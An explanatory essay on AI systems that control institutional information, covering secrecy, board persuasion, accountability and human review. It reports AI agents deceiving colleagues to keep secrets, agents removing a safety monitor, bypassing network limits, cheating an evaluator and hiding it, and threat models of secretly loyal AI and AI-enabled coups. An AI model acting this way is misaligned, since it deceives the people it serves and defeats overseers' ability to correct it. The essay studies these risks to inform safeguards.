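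It is fairly easy to get an assistant to disclose that it left something out. Cahyono added an instruction to keep essential information and to state in one line if the answer left out details. With that instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers had an undisclosed gap. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that share fell from 54% to 5%, while the share of answers missing something critical fell only from 68% to 58%. Because the instruction mostly adds the notice and not the missing facts, an institution could use a similar one and still keep the content secret.

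### When the reason is also a secret

Once people know that an assistant has withheld something, they will ask why, and the true reason may be confidential too. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) puts AI agents in this position. In its simulated company, four employees' personal agents divide up work on Slack. Alice and Carol both privately refuse to work with Bob because he has repeatedly harassed women at the company, but the project needs one of them to work with him. Their agents can read the private messages about this but have instructions not to reveal what their employees share privately. Another agent runs the discussion and keeps asking for "the actual obstacle".

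Alice's agent can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give in, which puts Alice with Bob. Refusing to explain is honest and keeps the real reason secret, but it may leave the work unassigned.

Taraz and colleagues ran 140 agents for Alice and Carol on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 presented a true consideration as if it were their real reason, and 28 did neither. No one had told the agents to deceive. Of the 41 that made false claims, 20 had already acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claims were false.

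They also varied how strictly the instructions demanded secrecy. The figures are percentages of 140 agents at each level.

| Secrecy instruction | Revealed the reason | Made a false claim | Gave a misleading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 21 | 38 |
| Standard | 29 | 29 | 47 |
| Strict | 1 | 28 | 41 |

The strict instruction almost eliminated leaks, but the share of agents that deceived their colleagues rose from 59% to 69%. Adding an instruction never to lie didn't help. Among 100 agents, 30 made false claims with it and 28 without it. Two closed models did so less often, with false claims from 4 of 20 Claude Opus 5 agents and 2 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents. But when Taraz and colleagues gave Alice's agent a chance to accept a movable appointment that clashed with Bob's meeting, GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs.

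An AI gatekeeper could easily face a similar conflict. Suppose the company has restricted the safety report because it expects a lawsuit that it hasn't announced. If the engineer asks why she can't see the report, a system instructed both to keep the lawsuit secret and to explain its refusals can't honestly do both. It might falsely tell her that the report is still a draft. This can harm her more than giving no reason, because she would wait for the final version and anyone who reviewed her complaint would look into the wrong question.

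The institution can avoid creating this conflict by letting the gatekeeper decline to explain, and by showing the recorded rule to someone who is allowed to know about the lawsuit.

The experiment can't show how often a gatekeeper would deceive people. All the results come from one scenario in an invented office, and some models seemed to suspect a test. The agents were also taking one employee's side in a dispute, which a gatekeeper has no reason to do. Taraz and colleagues told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else, although a gatekeeper in this position should do so. The finding that does apply to gatekeepers is that having to keep a secret while under pressure to explain can be enough to make an agent give false explanations.

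### Three ways to withhold

An assistant that won't tell an engineer everything can refuse openly, give a partial answer and say that it is partial, or give a partial answer without saying so.

| | What she reads | What she can do | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I can't show you the safety report. Contact the legal department." | Request access, appeal, or ask someone who has the report | That the report exists and she may not see it |
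| Marked omission | A summary of the published tests, and a note that the answer leaves out restricted material | Use the summary with caution and ask about the rest | That something relevant exists |
| Unmarked omission | The same summary without the note | Nothing, because she believes the answer is complete | Usually very little |

When an assistant leaves information out, it is often most useful for it to say so, because the user gets what she is allowed to see and knows that there is more. Leaving something out without saying so can be worse for her than answering "Nothing relevant exists". That answer might lead her to ask a colleague, whereas a fluent summary gives her no reason to keep looking. Unless someone else knows about the omission, no one can be held accountable for it.

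The argument for not telling readers that something was left out is that the notice can reveal what it was. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a user removes something from a draft before an assistant sends it. In one real conversation, a user asked an assistant to remove a password from some code, and the assistant removed it but then added a comment that repeated it. In tests of six models, about half of the finished texts mentioned the removal, and a reader who saw only the finished text could recover the removed item from about 13% of them.

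How much a notice reveals depends on its wording. The assistant could tell the engineer that it left out "the lawyers' memo on the Acme lawsuit", "legal material", or "some material". The most specific version would help her most with an appeal, but it would also reveal the lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues took 1,239 texts and deleted the sentence in each that mentioned the removal. The number of texts from which a reader could recover the removed item fell from 303 to 24. An institution can keep the notice and still get much of this protection by having ordinary software add a fixed sentence instead of letting the model write one.

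Even a notice with fixed wording can reveal something if it appears only when there is something to hide. An employee who suspects that the company is about to buy one of its 20 suppliers could ask the assistant about each one. If only one answer comes with the notice, the employee has identified the supplier. To prevent this, the assistant would have to attach the same notice to its answers about all 20. An agency's refusal to confirm or deny that a record exists works the same way.

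An AI assistant can give clues to a secret even if it never mentions it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that most models instructed to hide a secret word avoided it conspicuously, choosing topics and images unusually distant from it. Someone choosing between possible secrets could therefore pick the one that seemed to fit the text least. The avoidance did make the word much harder to guess without a list of options, with correct guesses falling from 45 to 2 out of 210.

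For most office secrets, a fixed notice that something has been left out would do little harm, whether or not people have a right to one. The hard cases are those where even a general notice would reveal too much, such as when the person asking is under investigation. The assistant may then have good reason to leave things out without saying so, as long as an overseer knows that it did.

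## How control of information becomes power over an institution

An overseer can't check what an assistant leaves out if the assistant withholds the same information from the overseer. Someone who controls an AI gatekeeper could therefore influence decisions that belong to a board, a court or a legislature by restricting what those bodies see. Officials did this long before computers, and sociologists and economists have explained much of how it works.

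### Official secrets and real authority

Around 1918, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that every bureaucracy tries to strengthen its position by keeping its knowledge and intentions secret (the passage appears in Harper's *Weber*, 2009). He accepted that some secrets are professionally justified, but thought that officials defend secrecy far beyond those cases. He also argued that officials resist when a parliament tries to find things out through its own experts, because a badly informed parliament is powerless.

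Weber called bureaucratic administration "domination through knowledge", a phrase quoted in Healy's *Official Secrets* (2006). This knowledge is partly technical expertise and partly the facts and documents that officials acquire by running the office and that outsiders lack. An AI gatekeeper that can open every file has a larger store of documents than any official ever had. Weber also described political leaders who monopolize secrets to protect themselves from opponents and ambitious followers. Secrecy can thus strengthen officials against their superiors, and leaders against anyone who might check or replace them.

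*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turned Weber's idea into an economic model. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A subordinate has real authority when he knows much more than his superior and wants roughly the same things. She can always overrule him, but she rubber-stamps his proposal because her own choice would probably be worse.

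Suppose a board has the final say over a company's projects. It learns enough to judge them with probability *E*, and management does with probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it likes best. If only management is informed, the board accepts management's proposal, so the probability that management in effect decides is:

> (1 − *E*) × *e*

If *e* is 0.9 and *E* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, management's share of the decisions doubles from 36% to 72%, even though the board's formal powers stay the same. If the best project would earn $10 million and management's favorite would earn half that on average, the company's expected earnings also fall, from $7.8 million to $5.6 million, before subtracting the cost of informing the board.

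Losing control can sometimes benefit a superior. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates look harder for good projects when a superior is less likely to overrule them. A superior with too much to oversee or too little time has to rely on subordinates anyway. Directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it.

In this model, however, an uninformed board knows that it is uninformed, whereas a board that reads a fluent answer with no sign that something was left out may think it knows enough to decide. And whoever controls the gatekeeper can lower *E* by restricting files, without knowing anything about the projects.

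### How true reports can mislead a board

A person can steer a rational decision-maker using only true reports, even if the decision-maker knows exactly what that person is trying to do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers apply to a board.

Suppose a chief executive wants the board to approve every project. The board wants to approve the sound ones and reject the others, and it considers both mistakes equally bad, so it approves a project if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Everyone knows that 30% of projects are sound. The board would reject every project if it had no further information, and would approve the sound 30% if it had full information.

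The chief executive controls the AI system that reviews projects for the board, including which tests it runs and what counts as a pass. He chooses tests that every sound project passes, but makes them lax enough that a fraction *q* of the unsound projects pass too. When the board sees a pass, Bayes's rule gives the probability that the project is sound:

> P(sound | pass) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

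The board approves only if this is at least 0.5, which means that 0.7*q* can't be more than 0.3. The largest *q* that works is therefore 3/7. Of 100 projects, the results are:

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The board approves all 60 projects that pass, twice as many as it would with full information. The system has made no false statements, since every project it reported as passing did pass.

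These reports are worthless to the board. If the board had rejected every project, it would have been right about 70 of them. With the reports it is also right about 70, the 40 it rejects and half of the 60 it approves. An auditor who examined only the rejections would find no mistakes.

The most important assumption is that the board knows its gatekeeper's reporting rule, and many boards won't. A board that knows how lax the tests are discounts a pass accordingly, which limits the chief executive to 60%. If the board wrongly believed that only sound projects could pass, he could make the tests so easy that all 100 passed, and the board would approve them all.

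The example also assumes that the board and the chief executive start with the same estimate, that the board has no other source of information, and that the board approves when the odds are exactly even. It further assumes that the chief executive can design the tests but can't change or hide a result.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops the last of these assumptions. In its model, a leader can sometimes replace the official report with a message of her choice, and readers can't tell when she has. Suppose the chief executive can turn any result into a pass more than three-sevenths of the time, and the board knows this. More than 30 unsound projects will then pass however strict the tests are, so the board should ignore the reports and reject everything. The chief executive therefore has a strong reason to convince the board that nobody can tamper with the system, and it would help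 him if the software were seen as neutral.

A board can protect itself somewhat by demanding better evidence. If it approved only projects with at least a 90% chance of being sound, the chief executive could get at most a third of them approved (0.3 ÷ 0.9), and nine in ten of those would be sound. But the board would then have to reject projects with an 80% chance of being sound, even though they are good bets.

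If 60% of projects were sound, a board with no information would approve every one. The chief executive's best strategy would then be to tell the board nothing rather than design clever tests.

### What AI may change

Human staff can design misleading tests too, but many of them would have to know about it. If a scheme needs 60 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting or leaking, the chance that all 60 stay quiet is less than 5%. If an AI system does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance is 77%. These numbers are invented, and real people influence each other, but a scheme is clearly more likely to stay secret when fewer people need to know. The lawyers who objected to Stellar Wind could do so only because the White House eventually let them see the program.

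An AI gatekeeper can also show each person different information, which gives it more power than showing everyone the same information. Suppose the board has five directors who decide by majority, and the system sends each of them the results of different tests. All five see a pass for each of the 30 sound projects. For 50 of the 70 unsound ones, three directors see a pass, and the system rotates which three. Each director still sees 60 passes, half of them for unsound projects, and votes for whatever passed. The board now approves 80 projects instead of 60.

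This works only if the directors vote without comparing their results. If they compared them, they would see that only the sound projects had five passes. A conversation before the meeting would defeat the scheme, unless the directors assumed they had all read the same thing.

A change to the rules also takes effect differently. If a chief executive tells 12 departments to stop sending fault reports to the board, some will ask why and some will forget. A change to the gatekeeper's settings applies to everyone from the next question onward, and he could reverse it the day before an inspection. (A good rule change would spread just as quickly.)

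*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutional control requires identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time. A gatekeeper can remove the information and leave the rest untouched, so nobody has to dismiss a director or rewrite the company's charter. Rosenbacke and colleagues also think that organizations lose control more by giving it away, one delegation at a time, than by AI taking it. An institution could lose control this way without anyone planning it, if each department hands its filing to the assistant for sensible reasons and nobody notices that the board now depends on it for everything.

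### Three routes to a coup

Some researchers worry about much larger seizures of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might use advanced AI to take over a state.

Leaders could gain power over an institution by replacing its soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Even dictators now depend on other people's cooperation, but with these systems they would no longer need it. The systems might not be built for a coup. In one scenario, a military in a hurry trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when they conflict.

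Another route is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve the institution but works for someone else. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Those successors would do the same to the next generation, until one was running something important, such as a military system.

The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest AI for themselves, perhaps citing security. They then use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political takeover.

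Controlling information helps with all of these, but most directly with the loyal workforce. A gatekeeper that serves only the institution's head is a small version of such a workforce, since it replaces the archivists, lawyers and secretaries who might have shown a file to someone the head wanted to keep it from. Hidden loyalty would also be unusually hard to notice in a gatekeeper, because withholding a document leaves little trace. With exclusive access, the power comes from the systems themselves, but leaders can cite need-to-know as a respectable reason to stop colleagues and regulators from learning how capable the strongest systems are.

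Forethought stresses that all three routes need AI far more capable than any available in April 2025, and better than top human experts in fields such as cyber attack and strategic planning. Withholding a file doesn't require such abilities, but it also achieves much less. A chief executive who misleads his board gains control of decisions the company could already make, whereas someone staging a coup has to control people or machines with weapons. Controlling information is therefore a more plausible way to take over an institution from within than to seize a country, though it could hide the preparations for a coup.

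### Who would benefit

An institution's leaders are in the best position to benefit from controlling information, because they may not have to tamper with anything. They can order staff to restrict a category of files, and most such orders have legitimate reasons. For example, if a company's fault reports on a battery are moved to the legal department's restricted folder a week before the board discusses it, the timing may be the only sign that something is wrong.

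An AI vendor could use instructions that its customers never see to make their assistants play down evidence of the vendor's own failures. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models, ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of developers, the businesses that build on its models. It also notes that developers may not know that OpenAI's messages exist. These messages have ordinary uses, such as adjusting a model's behavior to a user's age. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own deployments, like ChatGPT. That promise may not cover assistants that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

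Anyone else who alters the system could gain in the same way, including an employee who plants instructions for the assistant in a widely read document. In these cases the institution's leader is among the people deceived, so he has a strong reason to help investigators. If the leader is the one who benefits, he should not run the investigation.

An AI system might also withhold information that would lead people to correct it or shut it down, even if no person benefits. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident between May and July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the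 unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

The agents in these incidents concealed what they had done, which is very different from trying to control an institution. But a gatekeeper could be dangerous without that aim, because if it hid its mistakes, the people responsible for correcting it would have no reason to look for them.

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a leader, vendor or AI system took control of an institution through an AI gatekeeper. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI gatekeepers are new and a successful scheme would be hard to see. The best evidence that controlling information brings power still comes from human institutions. Harper's argues that Germany's security bureaucracy strangled the country's young democratic institutions in the years before and during the First World War, and that its secrecy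 hid mistakes that contributed to defeat. That is a magazine's short summary of a complicated history, and it doesn't separate the effects of secrecy from those of the war.

### Don't system administrators already have this power?

Whoever controls an AI gatekeeper can mislead the people who rely on its answers by leaving things out, without forging anything. Access to files alone doesn't give someone much power. System administrators can already read, change or delete almost any file, and few of them have taken over their employers. An administrator who wanted to mislead a board would have to forge documents, keep them consistent with each other and hope that nobody had a copy of the originals.

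Administrators are people, so they can refuse or report an improper order, although the CIA's three technicians did neither. Institutions can divide an administrator's powers among several people and log what each one does, and they could apply the same precautions to whoever sets the gatekeeper's rules.

### Couldn't AI reduce hoarding?

An AI assistant could also weaken officials' control of information, and this may turn out to be the more common result. Weber's officials were powerful because nobody else could find their documents or understand them. An assistant that searched every department's files might have linked GM's faulty ignition switch to its air bag failures years earlier, or told the USS Cole investigators about Mihdhar's visa. It could also record every request and refusal, which would be better than relying on officials who say they remember nothing. In Aghion and Tirole's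 model, an assistant like this makes it easier for the board to inform itself, so *E*, the probability that the board is informed, rises and the board regains real authority.

But these benefits depend on who controls the assistant. If the board chooses the tests, it can get full information and approve 30 projects out of 100, but if the chief executive chooses them, he gets 60 approved with the same software. Good records are also no use to a board that can search them only through an assistant the chief executive configures.

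### Can developers train models to refuse?

The most hopeful objection is that developers can train models not to hide things from lawful overseers. A gatekeeper trained this way could replace some of the protection an institution loses when it no longer needs the cooperation of officials who might object.

Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Its constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. In the January 2026 version, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse requests that would "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", including requests from Anthropic.

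OpenAI's wording is broader. In the 2025 Model Spec, the company says it won't allow people to use its models to manipulate others, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI rewrote much of the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found these "red-line" principles unchanged. He also welcomed a new section that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any evidence that oversight has been compromised. That section covers people overseeing the AI. A board overseeing the company that uses the AI has a different problem, because the AI gatekeeper may entirely obey the person the board is supposed to check.

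Two of OpenAI's red-line principles would be very useful to the battery engineer. One is that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and the other is that the important rules behind a model's behavior should be transparent. But OpenAI commits to them only in its own consumer products. It encourages business customers to follow them but doesn't require it, because they may not make sense in every case. That reason is fair, since a company's assistant has to be able to keep secrets, but the engineer's employer can still opt out of both principles.

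Anthropic and OpenAI disagree somewhat about how much a model should judge for itself. OpenAI argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean settling moral questions at a very broad level. Anthropic relies more on the model's character and values, and Mowshowitz thinks the October update, if anything, widened the difference. Both approaches carry risks for an institution. A gatekeeper that obeys any instruction that looks legitimate can serve someone who is abusing their position, while one that refuses instructions it judges illegitimate gives the company that trained its judgment some power over the institution.

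A willingness to refuse also doesn't help if the model can't recognize what it is doing. Someone who wants a gatekeeper to conceal a fraud from the inspector general will probably just ask it to move a folder or use a new set of tests. The chief executive in the board example never asks the system to lie, or even to withhold a result. To detect the problem, the system would need information about what the board is entitled to and why the tests changed. He could make this harder by having one system choose the tests and another write the reports.

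The training is also imperfect. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin reports. Anthropic likewise warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals. Anthropic wrote the document for its mainline models, and some of its specialized models don't fully fit it, so an agency that buys one can't assume that the same rules apply.

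The companies can also change these documents. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, says it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft. He is probably right, but as long as these documents are easy to amend, a customer's protection against the vendor depends on the vendor's restraint. Forethought recommends that governments also put rules against helping with coups into their contracts with AI developers, and that several independent groups test whether models follow those rules. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argues that no leader acting alone could remove government oversight or technically enforced contract terms.

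## Who sets the gatekeeper's rules and who answers for its decisions

Whatever developers promise about their models, someone at the institution has to answer for it when an AI gatekeeper wrongly withholds a document, and it can be harder to identify that person than to find the mistake.

Suppose the battery engineer was on the overheating investigation and the rules allowed her to read the safety report, but the assistant told her nothing relevant existed. She chose a vent design the report had ruled out, and the company discovered the problem when more batteries caught fire.

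An inquiry then reconstructs what happened. The general counsel's guidance restricted "material prepared for litigation". In its instruction to the assistant, the security office changed this to "documents about legal claims". The model, trained by an outside developer, suggested restricting the safety report because one page mentioned a customer's demand for compensation. A records clerk approved the label. By default, the vendor's software then removed the report from the engineer's search results without notifying her.

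| Who | What they can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| General counsel | "My guidance didn't cover this report, and nobody showed me the new wording." |
| Security office | "We wrote a rule about legal claims, not safety reports, and a person approved every label." |
| Vendor | "Our software hid what the customer had marked as restricted. The customer could have turned on notices." |
| Model developer | "We never saw the company's files or its rules, and we warn every customer that the model makes mistakes." |
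| Records clerk | "I saw a title and a suggested label. I had about a minute, and I'm not a lawyer." |

If any one of them had acted differently, the engineer would have received the report or at least known to ask for it. None of them lied or meant her to miss it.

### Who is to blame?

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole, and Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. At the battery company, the chief executive had never heard of the label, and blaming "the company" would let all five parties carry on as before.

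Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. People offer excuses on both points (it would have happened anyway, I didn't know, I had no choice). All five parties helped cause the engineer's denial, but some have much better excuses than others. The clerk didn't set the pace of her work. The general counsel didn't know about the new wording, though she could have asked to see it. The security office has the weakest excuse, because it widened a legal rule without consulting a lawyer and could have tried the new wording on twenty ordinary reports in an afternoon.

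That seems like the right answer, but reaching it required an inquiry that could establish what each person did and knew. In the General Motors ignition switch case, the investigator couldn't determine who, if anyone, had made the decisions. Thompson's approach also requires someone to notice the harm, and most false denials don't lead to anything as noticeable as a fire.

People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that if the machine learns, neither of them can predict its behavior, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed for it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that the usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

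The model developer could also use this defense, since it couldn't have known that its model would react to one sentence in one report. But anyone at the company could have predicted that the model would mislabel some reports. Critics of Matthias make much the same reply. A drug company has to answer for selling a drug even though it can't predict which patient will react badly to it. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity.

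Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the model's odd reading of that page, but someone can still have a duty to explain it, give the engineer her report, and look for other reports with the same wrong label. Such a duty is most of what Bovens means by accountability. An institution can assign it in advance, even if the model is unpredictable.

Matthias's argument is stronger when a system changes after its operator has tested it. ISOO's March 2026 notice on AI describes "open" systems, which may adapt to new information and give different outputs over time for similar inputs. If the security office had tested its instruction in May and the vendor had replaced the model in June, the office would have a much better excuse, and the vendor would have a worse one unless it had warned its customers.

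However, the clerk is the person most likely to get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it had too much water. With no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor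 without human failures.

The clerk is in a similar position. She approved a label without seeing the page that produced it, and only her name is on the approval. She did approve a wrong label, and Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless. But if the company retrains her and closes the inquiry, the faulty instruction will keep restricting reports.

### What human approval can catch

Having a person approve an AI system's output works as a safeguard only if that person notices mistakes. People tend to accept an automated system's output, a habit psychologists call automation bias, yet institutions often cite human approval as the reason their AI systems are safe.

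In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right about when something needed their attention. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. A clerk who relies on a gatekeeper to find the relevant files could similarly fail to notice when it leaves one out.

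In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. Neither experiment involved decisions about access to documents, so the exact rates may not carry over. Still, the radiologists could examine the whole image, while the clerk saw only a title.

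Approvers also need time. Suppose the battery company has 5,000 employees who each ask the assistant ten questions a day, and one answer in twenty involves a decision about restricted material, for a total of 2,500 decisions a day. Two clerks who each spent seven hours a day reviewing them would have about 20 seconds per decision. Reading a four-page document of 1,000 words takes around four minutes, so the company would need 24 clerks just to read one such document for each decision, and more to judge whether the decisions were right.

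If the system gets 2% of these decisions wrong, the clerks have 50 mistakes to catch each day. If they caught mistakes at the same rate as the very experienced radiologists, they would miss 27 of the 50, and at the rate of the inexperienced ones they would miss 40. They would probably do worse, because they have 20 seconds for each decision.

The federal government would have even less time to review each decision. It had over 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to an official quoted in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working on declassification and 649 inspecting their own agencies' classification programs. If each AI user caused one access decision a day, and all 2,033 employees dropped their other work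 to review them, they would have about 15 seconds for each decision.

At a conference on October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the staff or contractors for it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back, subject to conditions including a strong risk management framework, continuous monitoring and agents with "minimal privileges, minimal role".

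Rojas was talking about AI agents in general, and his conditions are sensible for many of them. But a gatekeeper can't easily meet the one about privileges, because it has to read the files it rules on. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever hands over the gun is still responsible for what happens.

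An agency may be unable to review every decision and still be responsible for all of them. In that case, it should focus its limited human review where mistakes do the most damage, which is usually in the rules.

### Why rule changes need more control than single decisions

In the classification system, each original decision governs hundreds of derivative ones on average, and an AI gatekeeper's instructions can have a similar reach. Suppose 12,000 of the battery company's 400,000 documents mention a legal claim, including all 4,000 that its lawyers prepared for litigation. When the security office replaced "material prepared for litigation" with "documents about legal claims", it could have closed off up to 8,000 more documents. Nobody moved a file or changed a password. The employees who used those documents got no notice, and many would assume that the search had found nothing.

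A clerk who reviews decisions one at a time is unlikely to catch this, because each denial follows the instruction. Reviewing the change itself is much easier. Before the new wording takes effect, the security office can run the old and new versions on the same archive and list every document whose status differs. Reading all 8,000 at four minutes each would take more than 500 hours, but a lawyer could read a random sample of 100 in a day. If half of the newly restricted documents were ordinary safety reports, the first ten sampled would almost certainly include one.

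*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for the backlog that builds up when decision rules move out of formal software and into the plain-language instructions that people give AI agents. In formal software, permissions and approval workflows control the rules. The plain-language instructions often have no owner, version history or tests, and nobody compares them with the official policy. Many organizations won't even have a list of them. The organization remains responsible for the decisions but has lost the controls that let it manage them. The paper offers a theory with illustrations instead of measurements, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

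People could easily create rule debt by accident. A manager who tells the assistant "don't bring up the Acme dispute with the design team" has written an access rule. Six months later the dispute is over and the manager has left, but the assistant may still be applying the instruction.

American classification rules are strictest about restricting information that was previously open. After officials have properly declassified and released information, they can reclassify it only if the agency head personally approves this in writing, document by document. The Obama administration's executive order applies a similar rule when an agency wants to classify unreleased information after someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. A senior official must take part in or direct that decision, again document by document. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official who extends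 how long information stays classified must also make reasonable attempts to notify everyone known to hold it.

These rules make it slow and embarrassing to hide something people have already seen. One employee could avoid both the delay and the embarrassment by editing the AI system's instructions, making thousands of documents unfindable without changing their official labels. An institution that wanted the same protection would treat any edit that closes off existing documents as a reclassification and notify the people who had been using them. If notifying them would reveal a secret, it should notify an overseer instead.

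### Delegation and its limits

The most obvious remedy for an accountability gap is to name one official to answer for each gatekeeper's rules and their results. That official would have to explain a wrong denial even if someone else caused it. The executive order does this for original classification authority. Each delegation must be in writing and identify the official by name or position, and the official can't pass the authority on except as the order allows. Agency heads must keep delegations to the minimum and make sure each official has a continuing need for the authority. Officials who skip their yearly training are supposed to lose the authority until they complete it.

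The order allows only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other government officials to make original classification decisions. An AI system is none of these, so it can't lawfully make such a decision unless the President changes the order. The Pentagon's planned ACME system could recommend or record such decisions, but an official would have to make them.

Responsibility is less clear for derivative classification, which accounts for nearly all the volume. The order requires "persons" who apply these markings to be identifiable by name and position or by a personal identifier. If software marks ten thousand pages overnight, the agency could name whoever started the job, who may not have read any of them. That would formally comply with the rule but create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for decisions they had little control over.

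The government can restrict delegation tightly. In a December 2009 order printed in the Federal Register (2010), President Obama let the Secretary of Agriculture classify information but barred the secretary from delegating that power. Rojas's proposal to let AI agents work without a person in the loop came from the same department. The order and the proposal don't conflict, since he wasn't talking about classification, but they show how differently an institution can treat a decision depending on whether it sees it as an exercise of authority or as IT work. Editing a gatekeeper's instructions looks like IT work, but in practice it decides who can read what.

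Delegating authority in writing doesn't ensure that the arrangement works in practice. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of original classification authority. At one of the five agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office inspected that year, four authorized officials hadn't made a classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years. None of the employees the inspectors interviewed there knew that the agency had a classification guide.

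ISOO found worse problems in the guides themselves. An authorized official must approve each guide personally and in writing, much as a named official would approve a gatekeeper's instructions. ISOO examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and only one had no deficiencies. Two lacked a signature or didn't list the proper authority. Three either gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. Nine is a small sample, but an AI system that relied on guides like these would have to fill in the gaps with its own judgments, which nobody would have authorized.

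ISOO's own guidance on AI doesn't name anyone either. Its March notice advises agencies to consult their chief information officer, chief information security officer, classification staff, IT staff and the manager for controlled unclassified information before they allow such material on an AI system. These are the right people to ask, but the notice doesn't make any of them answerable for the result. None of the later notices ISOO had listed by early November 2026 was about AI.

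Naming an official also carries the risk that Elish describes. If the official can't stop the system, see its instructions or refuse a vendor's update, the institution has only found a more senior person to blame. She needs the power to switch the gatekeeper off, enough staff to test it, and a vendor contract that requires notice before the model changes. She would then have little excuse for not knowing how the gatekeeper behaves.

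### Two signatures and a way around the system

The battery company could have found its mistake in minutes if it had kept every version of the instructions, with the date, author and reason for each change. Software developers have kept such records for decades. The classification rules similarly require each original decision to include the official's identity and a concise reason, unless that would reveal a secret.

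Requiring a second person to approve each change is stricter than the rules on original classification, which let one authorized official classify information alone. The difference is reasonable because an official who classifies a document leaves a marking that other people can see and challenge, while an edited instruction may leave nothing visible to the people it affects.

The second approver has to do some independent work. Several offices vouched for the Stellar Wind surveillance program, but each relied on the same lawyer's analysis. At the battery company, a colleague in the security office would probably have approved the new wording, because the mistake was a legal one. A lawyer who saw the list of 8,000 newly restricted documents would have been much more likely to catch it.

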